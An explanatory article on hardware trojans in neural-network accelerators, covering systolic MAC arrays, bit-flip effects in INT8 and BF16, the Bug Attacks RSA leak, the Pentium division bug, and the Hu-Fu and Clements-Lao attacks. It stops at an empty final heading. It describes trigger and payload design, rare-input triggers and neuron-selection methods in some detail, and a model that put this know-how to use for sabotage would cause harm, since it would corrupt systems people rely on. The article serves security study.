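# Hardware trojans in the multiply-accumulate arrays and activation-function units of neural accelerators

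## How a neural accelerator does arithmetic and what a trojan in it is

A neural accelerator is a chip, or part of one, that does the arithmetic of neural networks. Nearly all of this arithmetic is multiplication and addition, which thousands of small identical circuits do in parallel. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip during its design or manufacture. The term first meant tampering at the factory, but it now also covers sabotage by a designer, by a supplier of ready-made circuit designs, or through the design software.

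A trojan in the circuits that multiply and add changes what the chip computes without changing the network's weights or software, so an owner who checks both will find nothing wrong.

### From a layer to a sum of products

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, the activations, from the layer before it and computes a new list. For every number in the new list, the layer multiplies each incoming activation by a weight (a number that training has settled), adds up the products and puts the total through a nonlinear function. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, write this, give or take an index, as

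yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ + bᵢ, followed by φ(yᵢ)

where aⱼ is the j-th incoming activation, wᵢⱼ the weight that connects it to output i, bᵢ a constant and φ the nonlinear function. The sum of products is a dot product. The simplest φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. Softmax and normalization work on a whole list at once: softmax turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and normalization brings a list to a standard scale.

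A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiplications but only 4,096 evaluations of φ. Chip designers therefore devote much more chip area to multipliers than to the circuits that evaluate φ.

### The path of one dot product

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the whole datapath of Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running trained networks that Google put into its data centers in 2015. Google has since released newer generations, but the numbers below are for the first.

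Its core is a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 processing elements that pass numbers to their neighbours at every clock cycle. Each element contains a few registers and a multiply-accumulate unit (MAC), which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Before a computation starts, the chip shifts a block of weights into the grid from above, one weight per element, which takes 256 cycles. The weights then stay in place while the activations move through the grid, an arrangement called weight-stationary.

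Activations enter at the left edge and move one element to the right per cycle. Each element's MAC multiplies the incoming 8-bit activation by its stored 8-bit weight, adds the 16-bit product to the partial sum from the element above, and sends the result to the element below. At the bottom of the column, the sum includes 256 products. Each row starts one cycle after the row above it so that each activation meets the right partial sum, and the calculation therefore moves across the grid diagonally.

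The accumulators, registers that hold the running sums, sit below the grid. They are 32 bits wide because the sums can get large. The largest product of two signed 8-bit numbers is (−128) × (−128) = 2¹⁴, so 4,096 such products can add up to 2²⁶, which is too large for 16 bits but fits easily in 32. When a layer has more than 256 inputs, the array processes them in blocks of 256 and the accumulators add up the partial results.

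Other designs use an adder tree, which takes many products at once and adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, so 256 products need eight levels of adders. *Hu-Fu* (2018), an early work on trojans in neural hardware, covers both the tree and the MAC that adds one product at a time. The position of a sabotaged adder in the tree matters because an adder at the edge handles two products, while the last adder handles the entire sum. Graphics processors have tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices in one operation. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes those in Nvidia's Volta generation, which multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 64 multiply-adds per cycle. Their inputs are 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the sum can optionally be 32-bit.

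The finished sum is too wide for the next layer, which takes 8-bit inputs. Each integer in such a network represents a real number divided by a scale factor. The chip converts the sum to 8 bits by multiplying it by the ratio of the old scales to the new one, rounding, and clipping any value outside the 8-bit range. The activation-function unit applies φ before or after this step, depending on the design. In the TPU, this unit reads the accumulators and writes its results to an on-chip buffer, which supplies the next layer's input.

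### Number formats, and why some bits matter more

INT8 is an 8-bit integer format that represents whole numbers from −128 to 127. According to Jouppi and colleagues, multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, so designers like to use INT8 for inference (running a trained network). Training has mostly relied on floating point.

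A floating-point number has a sign bit, an exponent field that sets its order of magnitude, and a fraction field that fills in the digits. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. BF16 keeps the 8 exponent bits and cuts the fraction to 7, so it covers nearly the same range with much less precision. In both formats an ordinary number has the value

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + f)

where s is the sign bit, e the exponent field read as a whole number, and f the fraction, between 0 and 1.

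In BF16, the number 0.5 has e = 126 and f = 0. If the lowest fraction bit flips, 0.5 becomes about 0.504. If the lowest exponent bit flips, it becomes 1. If the highest exponent bit flips, e jumps from 126 to 254 and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a zero in that top bit, and most weights and activations are smaller than 2, so flipping it usually ruins the sum the number enters. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on accelerators, likewise reports that a flip in the top exponent bit can wreck a network, while small random noise on weights or inputs mostly has little effect.

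Bit flips do less damage to integers than to floating-point numbers, because flipping one bit changes an INT8 value by at most 128. A flip near the top of the 32-bit accumulator can add or subtract about a billion, but rescaling then clips the result to between −128 and 127, which limits the error in any one activation. Floating-point hardware has no such limit unless designers add one.

### One bad element, reused 256 times

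The array is much smaller than the layers that run on it, so each layer reuses the same circuits many times. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and runs on a 256 by 256 weight-stationary array. The array has to process the weight matrix in 16 × 16 = 256 tiles, each 256 by 256. Under the mapping that Zhang and colleagues give, the weight from input j to output i goes to row j mod 256 and column i mod 256.

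Suppose one of the 65,536 processing elements is faulty. It serves every output channel whose index leaves a particular remainder when divided by 256, which is 16 of the 4,096 channels, and it computes 16 of the 4,096 products in each. The fault therefore corrupts 256 of the 16.8 million products and makes 16 activations wrong. If the next layer has the same shape, each of its 4,096 outputs depends on those 16 activations, so the error spreads to all of them.

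This count assumes the fault is in the element's weight register, multiplier or adder. A fault in the link that forwards activations to the right would affect more of the array, because every element downstream in the row would receive the wrong number. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) treats link faults separately, with different remedies for each.

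The size of the error depends on the bit's position. *FLARE* (2026), a method for locating faulty elements, models a weight register with one bit stuck at a fixed value. If the loaded weight already has that value in that bit, there is no error. Otherwise, the weight is off by a power of two, and the product is off by that power of two times the activation.

As an invented but plausible example, suppose INT8 weights and activations scatter around zero with a typical size of 30. The correct sum over 4,096 products is then typically about 30 × 30 × √4,096 = 57,600. A weight register with the bit worth 64 stuck at one adds 64 to about half of the 16 weights it holds for each affected output. The typical error is 64 × 30 × √8, or roughly 5,400, which is about a tenth of the correct sum. If the bit worth 2²⁰ is stuck at one in the partial sum that leaves the element, each positive partial sum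 in which that bit should be zero increases by about a million, or about 18 times the correct sum.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a TPU-like array at the gate level, inserted stuck bits at random into its arithmetic circuits, and ran a speech-recognition network on it. With four faulty MACs out of about 65,000, accuracy fell from 74.13% to 39.69%. They traced the drop to errors in the high-order bits of the MAC outputs.

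They then added a bypass so that a known faulty MAC contributes nothing, and the same network tolerated the loss of a quarter of its MACs with negligible harm. AlexNet, an image classifier, suffered more until they retrained it around the missing weights. A network can evidently lose many products without much harm, but a few very large wrong ones can do serious damage, and an attacker could choose to cause errors of that kind.

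The array runs one layer after another, so the data of each layer pass through the same faulty elements, as *Monitor Placement for Fault Localization in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2023) points out. Dataflow accelerators give each layer its own circuits, so a fault or trojan in one layer's circuits would affect only that layer's computation. Some errors disappear during computation, and *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2020) accounts for this. ReLU turns a wrong negative number into the same zero as a correct one, and rounding removes small differences.

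### Trigger and payload

A trojan usually has two parts. The trigger is the condition that activates it, such as a rare value on some wires. The payload is what the trojan then does to the computation, such as changing a bit in a MAC's product or distorting the curve that an activation-function unit computes.

A chip that always multiplies wrongly is likely to fail post-manufacture tests, so most attackers in the research literature use a trigger that keeps the payload inactive until something happens that a tester is unlikely to try. Lee and colleagues found a few trojans that are always on, which rely on payloads that harm only certain input images.

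### Who could insert one, and what they would know

In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) hold that nobody can add a trojan circuit to a chip once it is packaged. That leaves design, integration (when a company combines its own circuits with purchased ones) and manufacturing. *Hardware Trojans* (2021) lists three kinds of company with the opportunity to add one: suppliers of circuit designs, chip developers, and foundries, which make chips for other companies. It counts seven attack models, one for each combination in which at least one of the three is dishonest.

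Rekhi and colleagues rank the designer as the most dangerous adversary, then the integrator, then the manufacturer. A designer knows the circuit's internals and can pick a trigger that almost never occurs by accident. A manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, which makes the trojan easier to spot. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) describes the same difficulty for a foundry attacker, who must find empty space on the silicon and then run wires from there to the target.

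But a foundry attacker does not need to add anything. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) compared electron-microscope images of chips from four manufacturing generations. In all four, it found pairs of standard cells, the prefabricated gates from which designers assemble a chip, that look alike but compute different functions. Most pairs were a gate and its logical inverse. One person with access to the layout files could swap one for the other. The paper demonstrates a backdoor in a small general-purpose processor, so it does not show what a swap would do to a multiplier array, but it weakens the argument that the factory is the least worrying place for an attack.

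These parties differ widely in what they know about the network that will run on the chip. A supplier who sells a ready-made MAC array controls every gate in it but may not know who will buy it. A foundry receives the geometry of transistors and wires. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues observe in *Evil from Within* that the trained network often does not exist yet when the accelerator goes into production. Their trojan, which replaces weights as they arrive from memory and does not change the arithmetic, must therefore be programmed after the chip is in the field.

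An insider may know far more about the networks a chip will run. Google designed the TPU and also wrote the networks for it, and Jouppi and colleagues evaluated the chip on six of the company's own applications. Custom hardware can also give an outsider this knowledge. *HAMLOCK* (2025) assumes that a customer sends a trained model to an untrusted manufacturer for deployment.

The vendor of a design tool may be able to insert a trojan without seeing the victim's network. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) assumes that the attacker has no access to the network or its training data but can tamper with the compiler that turns the trained network into a circuit. The tampered compiler runs on the victim's computer with the network as its input, so it can find the last layer by itself and put the trojan there.

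An attacker who puts a trojan in the arithmetic does not need most of this knowledge, since every network on the chip uses the same multipliers. But without the network, the attacker cannot predict which answer a wrong product will change, or whether it will change any.

### Trojans, defects and induced faults

Chips also go wrong without an attacker. *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (2024) distinguishes bugs, manufacturing faults and trojans by intent. A bug is an unintentional error in the design, a manufacturing fault is an unintentional flaw in the product, and a trojan is a deliberate modification. An accidental defect that testing misses can cause silent data corruption, a wrong result with no error signal, which looks to the user exactly like the effect of a trojan.

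Induced faults are also deliberate, but the attacker causes them in a finished chip that contains no trojan. Lee and colleagues list clock and supply-voltage glitches, lasers, electromagnetic pulses, and Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, as ways to induce faults. In one experiment they cite, clock glitches in 0.1% of cycles significantly degraded a network's accuracy. An attacker who induces faults needs access to the running machine, either physically or as another user. An attacker who inserts a trojan may need no access after the chip leaves the factory, if the trigger can occur without their help.

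A product that is too large by 64 does the same harm whether a dust particle or a saboteur caused the error. Measurements on accidental defects and deliberately injected errors are therefore good evidence of what a trojan's payload could do, but weaker evidence of the odds of finding a trojan. Factory tests check for a limited set of known defects, usually one faulty gate at a time, whereas a trojan can have any size and structure, as *On the Difficulty of Inserting Trojans in Reversible Computing Architectures* (2017) notes. Random defects also understate what a careful attacker could achieve. Lee and colleagues cite work in which 10 to 20 well-chosen bit flips in the stored weights reduced a network to guessing, though choosing them required full knowledge of the network.

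### Measuring size and effect

Every case, accidental or not, has to answer two questions: how small is the change, and what does it do?

The usual measure of a trojan's size is area overhead, the circuitry it adds as a percentage of a baseline circuit, so the figure depends on which baseline is used. *WrapNet* (2020) gives the area of a single 8-bit MAC with a 32-bit accumulator as 1,298 square micrometres in a 28-nanometre process. An addition of 13 square micrometres is then 1% of one MAC but about 0.000015% of an array of 65,536 MACs, not counting memory and the rest of the chip. On a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user configures after purchase, researchers count lookup tables and flip-flops, its basic logic and storage cells, and percentages of those do not translate into square micrometres. A trojan that only swaps a cell or exchanges two wires can have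 practically no overhead.

A trojan's effect also has no single unit of measurement. Researchers report the loss of accuracy for an image classifier, the quality of the text for a language model, and whether the network still learns for a training run. The trigger complicates all of these measures, because an average hides rare events. A payload that makes the answer wrong every time it acts, but acts only once in a million inferences, lowers measured accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

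## A multiplier that is wrong for one pair of numbers

A sabotaged multiplier with the narrowest trigger gives a wrong product for only one pair of numbers. Biham, Carmeli and Shamir showed in *Bug Attacks* (2008) that such a multiplier is enough to break RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, even if only one low-order bit of the product is wrong. They knew of no real attack of this kind, and they were writing about ordinary processors, not neural accelerators. Their case is still a useful benchmark for how much damage a very small error can do.

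### How one wrong product gives away a key

RSA uses a public number n, the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone can use the public exponent e to encrypt a message M by computing C = Mᵉ mod n, the remainder when Mᵉ is divided by n. The key's owner uses the secret exponent d to recover the message by computing M = Cᵈ mod n. Anyone who learns p can work out d.

Biham and colleagues assume numbers of 1,024 bits. A processor multiplies words of 32 or 64 bits, so the software cuts each long number into words and multiplies every word of one number by every word of the other. Suppose the processor gets a × b wrong for one pair of words a and b. Squaring a long number then goes wrong only if the number contains both words. With 32-bit words, a random 1,024-bit number contains both with a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁴, so the owner will practically never see an error.

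An attacker who can submit a chosen ciphertext doesn't have to wait for this to happen by chance. To save time, many programs decrypt in two halves, one modulo p and one modulo q, and then combine the results. The attacker knows neither prime, but √n lies between the smaller one, p, and the larger one, q. They choose a ciphertext C close to √n whose lowest words are a and b. C is larger than p, so reducing it modulo p scrambles it and removes a and b, but it is smaller than q, so reducing it modulo q leaves it unchanged. When the program then squares both numbers, only the q half multiplies a by b.

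The decrypted number M′ is therefore right modulo p and wrong modulo q. That makes (M′)ᵉ − C a multiple of p but not of q, so its greatest common divisor with n is p, which a computer finds almost instantly. As a small example, let p = 11, q = 17, n = 187 and e = 3. For C = 13, the correct message is 106. If the q half comes out as 5 instead of 4, the combined result is 73. Then 73³ − 13 = 389,004 = 11 × 35,364, and its greatest common divisor with 187 is 11.

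Programs that do not split the work are also vulnerable, but attacking them takes more effort. They go through the secret exponent bit by bit, squaring a running value each time and also multiplying it by C if the bit is 1. The attacker looks for a C that contains b and makes the running value contain a just when the program reaches the unknown bit. A wrong decryption then means the bit is 1. With 32-bit words, this takes about 1,000 decryptions on the victim's machine and 2³⁷ trial computations on the attacker's own. With 64-bit words, the number of trial computations rises to 2⁷⁰.

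OAEP, a standard padding scheme that lets the program reject malformed messages, makes the attack even harder but does not remove the leak, because the attacker can infer from a rejection that an error occurred. Blinding works better because the program mixes a random number into the ciphertext before decrypting it, so the attacker no longer controls which words are multiplied together.

RSA is this fragile because its arithmetic is exact. No step rounds, so an error in the last bit carries through to the final result, which the attacker can compare with the correct one.

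### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, had a similar error, introduced by accident. It divided numbers much as people do on paper, one digit of the quotient at a time. It looked up each digit in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of the divisor and of the remainder so far. The digits ranged from −2 to 2, so a later digit could correct for an earlier one that was slightly off. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0, and later digits could not correct for an error that large.

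Intel blamed a script that had left out a few entries. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table off the silicon under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. The missing entries follow a boundary line that is wrong by one step, so he thinks the mistake was in the mathematics. Intel's correction filled all the unused entries with 2, which simplified the table and reduced it from 112 rows of circuitry to 74. The correct circuit was smaller than the faulty one, so nobody could have found this error by looking for extra transistors.

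A division reached a bad entry only after several unlikely intermediate results in a row. Intel estimated that this happened in one of every 8.77 billion random divisions, and the error was usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit. In the worst known case, 4,195,835 / 3,145,727, the chip returned 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

Intel found the error in its own tests in mid-1994 and quietly corrected the design. The mathematician Thomas Nicely found it independently, and his account of the search, *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011), shows how hard such an error is to pin down. He was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) and checking his results by a second method and on other processors. In June 1994 one of his totals disagreed with a published value. He spent months checking his own code and found a compiler bug in the process. In October he traced a new discrepancy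 to 1/824,633,702,441, and he blamed the chip only after three different Pentium machines had given the same wrong answer. In December Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

Intel had estimated that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, estimated once every few days. Estimates can differ this much because the rate depends on which numbers a program divides. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) confirms the rate of about one in nine billion for random numbers. But when Pratt divided whole numbers below 100 after subtracting a millionth from each, one division in 400 had a relative error of at least a millionth. A rate measured on random inputs is therefore a poor guide to any particular program, including a neural network, whose weights and activations are far from random.

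### A trojan made of slow gates

*A Design Methodology for Stealthy Parametric Trojans* (Ghandali, Becker and colleagues, 2016) presents a design for a faulty multiplier, which Biham and colleagues did not provide. Its trojan slows some of the existing gates without adding or removing any.

Signals in a chip have to pass through the logic before the next clock tick, or the chip stores a wrong bit. A multiplier contains an enormous number of paths from input to output, and a slow path causes an error only when a change has to travel its full length. The trigger is therefore a sequence of two multiplications, where the first sets the wires to one state and the second switches them.

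Ghandali and colleagues worked with a model of a 32-bit multiplier whose longest path normally takes 2,520 picoseconds. They first searched for a path that random inputs almost never use, checking at each step that at least one input does use it. Then they spread the extra delay over the gates on that path. Those gates also belong to many other paths, so the researchers used an optimization program to search for the distribution of delay that caused the fewest errors elsewhere.

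Both steps made errors much rarer. When they crudely stretched a path's delay to 5,040 picoseconds, the least error-prone of 750 randomly chosen paths caused errors for 174 of 10,000 random inputs, while the path from their search caused errors for 4. With a smaller and better distributed delay, the same path caused one error in 5 million inputs. In another test, the circuit was late for the input sequence their search had produced, but for none of 260 million random inputs, which took more than 240 hours to simulate.

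The attacker can set the error rate by choosing the delay. With a total delay of 3,150 picoseconds and a clock period of 2,800 picoseconds, about one random multiplication in 16 million gave a wrong result. For an attack on elliptic-curve key exchange, Ghandali and colleagues assumed a much rarer fault, affecting one operand pair in 2⁴⁸. They estimated that the attack would take 2³⁹ steps of curve arithmetic after a one-off preparation of 2⁵⁰ simpler steps, and considered that practical.

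These rates come from simulation. On a real chip, delays also change with temperature, supply voltage and age, so a trojan tuned this finely might act more often than planned, or never. Moving it to a neural accelerator would also make it harder to hide. Two consecutive multiplications of 8-bit numbers have only 2³² possible inputs, against 2¹²⁸ for 32-bit numbers. And at 700 million multiplications per second, a multiplier that fails only once in 16 million products still fails about 40 times a second.

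### What one wrong product does to a decision

Whether 40 wrong products a second matter to a neural network depends on how large the errors are and where they occur. If the hardware gets one product in a layer's sum z = Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ wrong by δ, the sum becomes z + δ, whatever the other products are. The activation function φ then passes on an error of roughly φ′(z) × δ, where φ′(z) is its slope at z. ReLU passes on the whole error if z and z + δ are both positive, and none of it if both are negative.

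An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Let s_A be the top score, s_B the runner-up and m = s_A − s_B the margin between them. Let g_A and g_B be the sensitivities of the two scores, meaning how much each changes when z grows by one. For a small error, the new margin is

m′ ≈ m − (g_B − g_A) × δ

and B overtakes A when

(g_B − g_A) × δ > m.

For B to win, the error times the sensitivity has to exceed the margin. The same condition holds for every other class, with its own margin and sensitivity. The condition is only approximate for a large error, because the slopes change as the error grows. It is exact in the last layer, where the sums are the scores. There, if the wrong product belongs to B's sum, then g_B = 1 and g_A = 0, so B wins when δ exceeds m.

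### The same error in INT8

In a layer with 1,024 inputs, where weights and activations again have a typical size of 30, a typical product is 900. If the signs are random, the products largely cancel and the sum has a standard deviation of 900 × √1,024 = 28,800.

Many INT8 networks use only the values from −127 to 127, so products lie between −16,129 and 16,129. If the faulty multiplier returns another possible product, the error is at most 32,258, or 1.12 times the spread. If the fault can set all 16 output bits to any value, the error could reach about 49,000, or 1.7 times the spread. Both errors occur only when the correct product is at one end of its range. If the correct product is typical and the multiplier returns the largest possible product with the opposite sign, the error is about 17,000, or 0.6 times the spread. If it returns another typical product, the error is about 1,300.

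Next, the chip converts the sum back to 8 bits. If it scales the sums so that 127 corresponds to four times the spread, one step of the output equals about 907, and a typical output is about 32 steps. An error of 1 in the product, which would be enough to reveal an RSA key, changes the rounded output in only about one case in 900. The error of 32,258 moves the output by about 36 steps, slightly more than the size of a typical output.

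That is a large error in one activation, but each sum in the next layer combines 1,024 activations. With a typical weight of 30, the error shifts each sum by about 36 × 30 = 1,080, or 4% of the sums' spread. If the weights have random signs, the relative error stays near 4% in later layers, because the errors cancel just as the correct products do.

The same wrong product therefore changes a score about 30 times as much in the last layer as in an earlier one. Ten random scores with a spread of 28,800 have an average gap of about 15,500 between the top two. An error of 32,258 in the runner-up's sum would usually close that gap if it had the right sign, but a shift of 1,080 rarely would. A trained classifier's confident predictions have wider margins than random scores, so a single error in an early layer puts only its predictions with narrow margins at risk.

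The number of errors in each inference depends on how often the faulty pair comes up. There are 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, few enough for a tester to try them all on a single multiplier, while a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs computes 16.8 million products. If the values follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 30, the pair (30, 30) comes up about once in 15,000 products. If the design of the multiplier is wrong for that pair, every multiplier in the array shares the flaw, and each pass through the layer would contain about 1,100 wrong products. The pair (127, 127) would come up once in more than 300 billion products, or about once in 20,000 passes.

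Pratt's warning about random inputs applies to that last figure. Designers often choose the scale so that the largest weight becomes exactly 127, and a white pixel may also be 127. This pair could then occur far more often in real data than under the bell curve, and an attacker who supplies the image could ensure this. If only one of the 65,536 processing elements is faulty, all these counts fall by a factor of 65,536.

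### A flipped exponent bit in BF16

One flipped bit can turn the BF16 number 0.5 into 0.504 or into 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the 1,024 products have a typical size of 0.5 and random signs, their sum has a spread of 16. A flip in the lowest fraction bit of one product shifts the sum by 0.02% of its spread, and a flip in the lowest exponent bit shifts it by 3%. The network would tolerate either error about as well as it tolerates a typical INT8 error.

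A flip in the highest exponent bit shifts the sum by about 10³⁷ times its spread, which is more than any realistic margin can absorb. In the last layer, the network picks the affected class if the product is positive and never picks it if the product is negative. In an earlier layer, ReLU sets a huge negative sum to zero, but a positive one passes to the next layer, where it outweighs the other 1,023 activations. Each sum there becomes the faulty activation times a weight, so it no longer depends on the image. If the weight is 2 or more, the result exceeds the largest number the format can represent and becomes infinite. Adding infinities of opposite sign then produces NaN ("not a number"), which turns every sum it enters into NaN.

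A network thus tolerates most single wrong products in INT8, and in BF16 it tolerates errors in the fraction and the lowest exponent bits. It does not tolerate an error in a high exponent bit, and a large integer error in the last layer can change the result when the top scores are close. To cause reliable damage in integer hardware, an attacker has to corrupt many products at once, alter the sum after the multiplier, or target the last layer.

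## Skipped sums and altered neurons in image classifiers

Research on trojans in neural-network hardware began around 2018, and Warnecke and colleagues credit two papers with the idea. Both attack image classifiers, and both get around the fact that a single wrong product rarely changes a network's classification. *Hu-Fu* presents a circuit that leaves many of the products out of a sum. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, change the finished outputs of a few neurons (the parts of a layer that each compute one activation). Much of the later work is about how few values an attacker needs to change.

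### A sum that leaves out terms

The attacker in *Hu-Fu* sells both the accelerator and the software that prepares networks for it. They can tamper with the circuit and the training, but they cannot control the images that the customer's camera takes. That rules out the usual backdoor in a network's weights, which works only when the image contains a certain feature, such as a pair of glasses. *Hu-Fu* also treats a trojan in hardware alone as too crude, because it can crash a classifier or swap two of its outputs but cannot make the network recognize a stranger as a particular employee.

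The attacker divides the weights into two groups. Normally the adders sum all the products. Once the trigger fires, the circuit replaces the second group's products with zero, so the sum includes only the first group's. Which products it drops depends on the accelerator. Image classifiers usually slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. If the chip computes the nine products of a 3 by 3 kernel at once, the trojan keeps the five that form a cross and drops the four corners. If it computes eight input channels at once, the trojan keeps two and drops six.

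As a simplified example, suppose that for a picture of an airplane, the first group adds 2 to the airplane score and 5 to the automobile score, while the second group adds 6 and −1. The full sums are 8 and 4, so the network outputs "airplane". Without the second group, it outputs "automobile".

Weights do not split like this by chance, so the attacker trains the network in two rounds. In the first round, they keep the second group of weights at zero and train the first group to produce the wrong behavior. In the second round, they keep the first group fixed and train the second group to correct that behavior, until the whole network is about as accurate as a normally trained one.

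*Hu-Fu* tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with a trojan that swaps airplanes and automobiles. With the trigger off, the network that keeps the crosses classified 91.78% of the images correctly, compared with 91.79% for a network without the trojan. With the trigger on, it classified 95.2% of airplanes as automobiles and 90.1% of automobiles as airplanes, while its accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. The version that keeps two channels out of eight swapped 56.9% of airplanes and 84.0% of automobiles.

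On a face-recognition task with 1,283 people, swapping two people's identities worked every time. Passing off a stranger as someone else, the attack that motivates the design, was less reliable. The researchers left one man out of the normal training data and trained the first group of weights to identify him as another man. With the trigger on, the network did so for 78.9% of his pictures in one hardware style and 70% in the other. With the trigger off, it still did so for 12.2% and 44.4%, so the second version would often have given him access without the trigger.

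*Hu-Fu* claims that the payload adds almost no hardware on an FPGA. Each processing element already has a reset signal, so the attacker needs only a trigger wire and one OR gate, which fits into a logic block that the element already uses. The claim rests on a simple simulation, and the paper gives no count of lookup tables. It also omits the counter that a design adding one product at a time needs to track which products to drop, and the extra circuitry that a well-hidden trigger needs beyond a single wire.

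The attacker has to supply the network as well as the chip. If the customer ran a network with ordinary weights, the circuit would still reduce its accuracy, but the attacker could not choose which mistakes the network made.

### Choosing which neurons to alter

Clements and Lao start from a network that someone else has trained. They assume the designer may build its weights permanently into the chip, so an attacker in the supply chain can read them all. They also assume the attacker has never seen the training or test images. The attacker picks one image and wants the chip to misclassify it but classify every other image normally.

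They choose a layer and record the activations that the image produces there. Then they treat these activations as the input to the rest of the network and look for a small change that alters the answer. For each neuron i in the layer, they estimate how much the score of each class would change if the neuron's output grew. If d_c is this change for class c, and A is the class that the network currently picks, the neuron's rating is

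S(i) = β₁ × |min(d_A, 0)| + β₂ × Σ max(d_c, 0)

where the sum covers all classes except A, and β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the two terms. A neuron gets a high rating if raising its output lowers the score of A and raises the scores of its rivals, so that it closes the decision margin from both sides. The attacker raises the neuron with the highest rating, recalculates the ratings and repeats this until the answer changes. If a neuron reaches the largest value it can have, they continue with the others. To force a specific wrong class, they use a similar rating that favors that class over all others, and they also lower the outputs of some neurons.

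They tested this on seven-layer networks for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the MNIST network, altering an average of 0.03% of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth layer, or fewer than two neurons, was enough to cause a misclassification. The paper's abstract gives 0.03% as the share needed to obtain a specified wrong class, but in the detailed results that figure is for an easier attack, in which any wrong class will do. Obtaining a specified class took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons.

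The number of neurons an attacker must alter also depends on how far the attacker can push each one. The 0.03% comes from a network with ReLU, whose outputs have no upper limit. In a separate test with random images, a targeted attack on the same layer had to alter about 5 neurons with ReLU and about 89 with tanh, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1. INT8 hardware clips every activation, so an attack on it would probably have to alter more neurons than the ReLU results suggest.

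Targeted attacks are also easier with random images than with real ones. In the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network, an attack had to alter about 30 neurons for a random image and nearly nine times as many for a real photograph.

Attacks on layers near the output need to change fewer neurons. When the trigger was a real digit and any wrong answer counted as success, the MNIST attack had to change about 27 neurons in the first layer but only one in each of the last two. The percentage of neurons changed rises from 0.17% to 10% only because the layers shrink from 15,680 neurons to 10.

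In every setting, the altered network classified all the test images the same way as the original. This is unsurprising, because the trojan does nothing unless the activations match those of the one chosen image. Clements and Lao ran everything in software. They sketched possible triggers and payloads but built no circuit and measured no area. Their trigger has to detect a pattern of activations in the preceding layer, which can contain thousands of values. Comparing all of them would require a large circuit, while comparing only a few might let ordinary images also activate the trojan.

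*A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) argues that extra circuitry could reveal several early designs, including PoTrojan, which adds neurons and connections to a trained network's circuit. Clements and Lao themselves suggest training the network to resist small disturbances, so that an attacker has to alter more neurons and the larger trojan is easier to find.

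*HAMLOCK* needs a simpler trigger circuit because it splits the attack between the network and the hardware, as *Hu-Fu* does. The attacker adjusts the weights so that at most three neurons respond unusually strongly when an image contains a chosen mark. The trojan only has to monitor those neurons and then alter the final scores. On hardware without the trojan, the adjusted network still classifies marked images correctly, so checking the software alone does not reveal the attack.

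### Attacks without the network's weights

*Hardware Trojans for Confidence Reduction and Misclassifications on Neural Networks* (Grailoo, Leier and Pagliarini, 2022) presents eight trojans that require neither knowledge of the network nor tampering with the design software. Some cause wrong answers, and others reduce the network's confidence, the probability that softmax assigns to the top class. On MNIST, the trojans achieved these goals with a 100% success rate.

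Suppose a classifier's final scores are 6, 2 and 0, which give the top class a probability of 98%. If a trojan halves all three scores, their order stays the same but the probability falls to 84%. A system that sends every answer below 90% to a person for review would then send this one unnecessarily, and a test that only counts correct answers would not detect the change. The attacker does not need the weights, because the final scores mean the same thing in every classifier.

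A trojan in a single first-layer neuron can sometimes sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes such a trojan in a spiking network, whose neurons exchange pulses instead of numbers. The network ran on an FPGA and classified playing cards by suit. Once active, the trojan made the network answer "hearts" every time, which reduced its accuracy from 85% to 25%. The result may not carry over to ordinary networks, where Clements and Lao needed to alter dozens of first-layer neurons.

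### Which weights matter most

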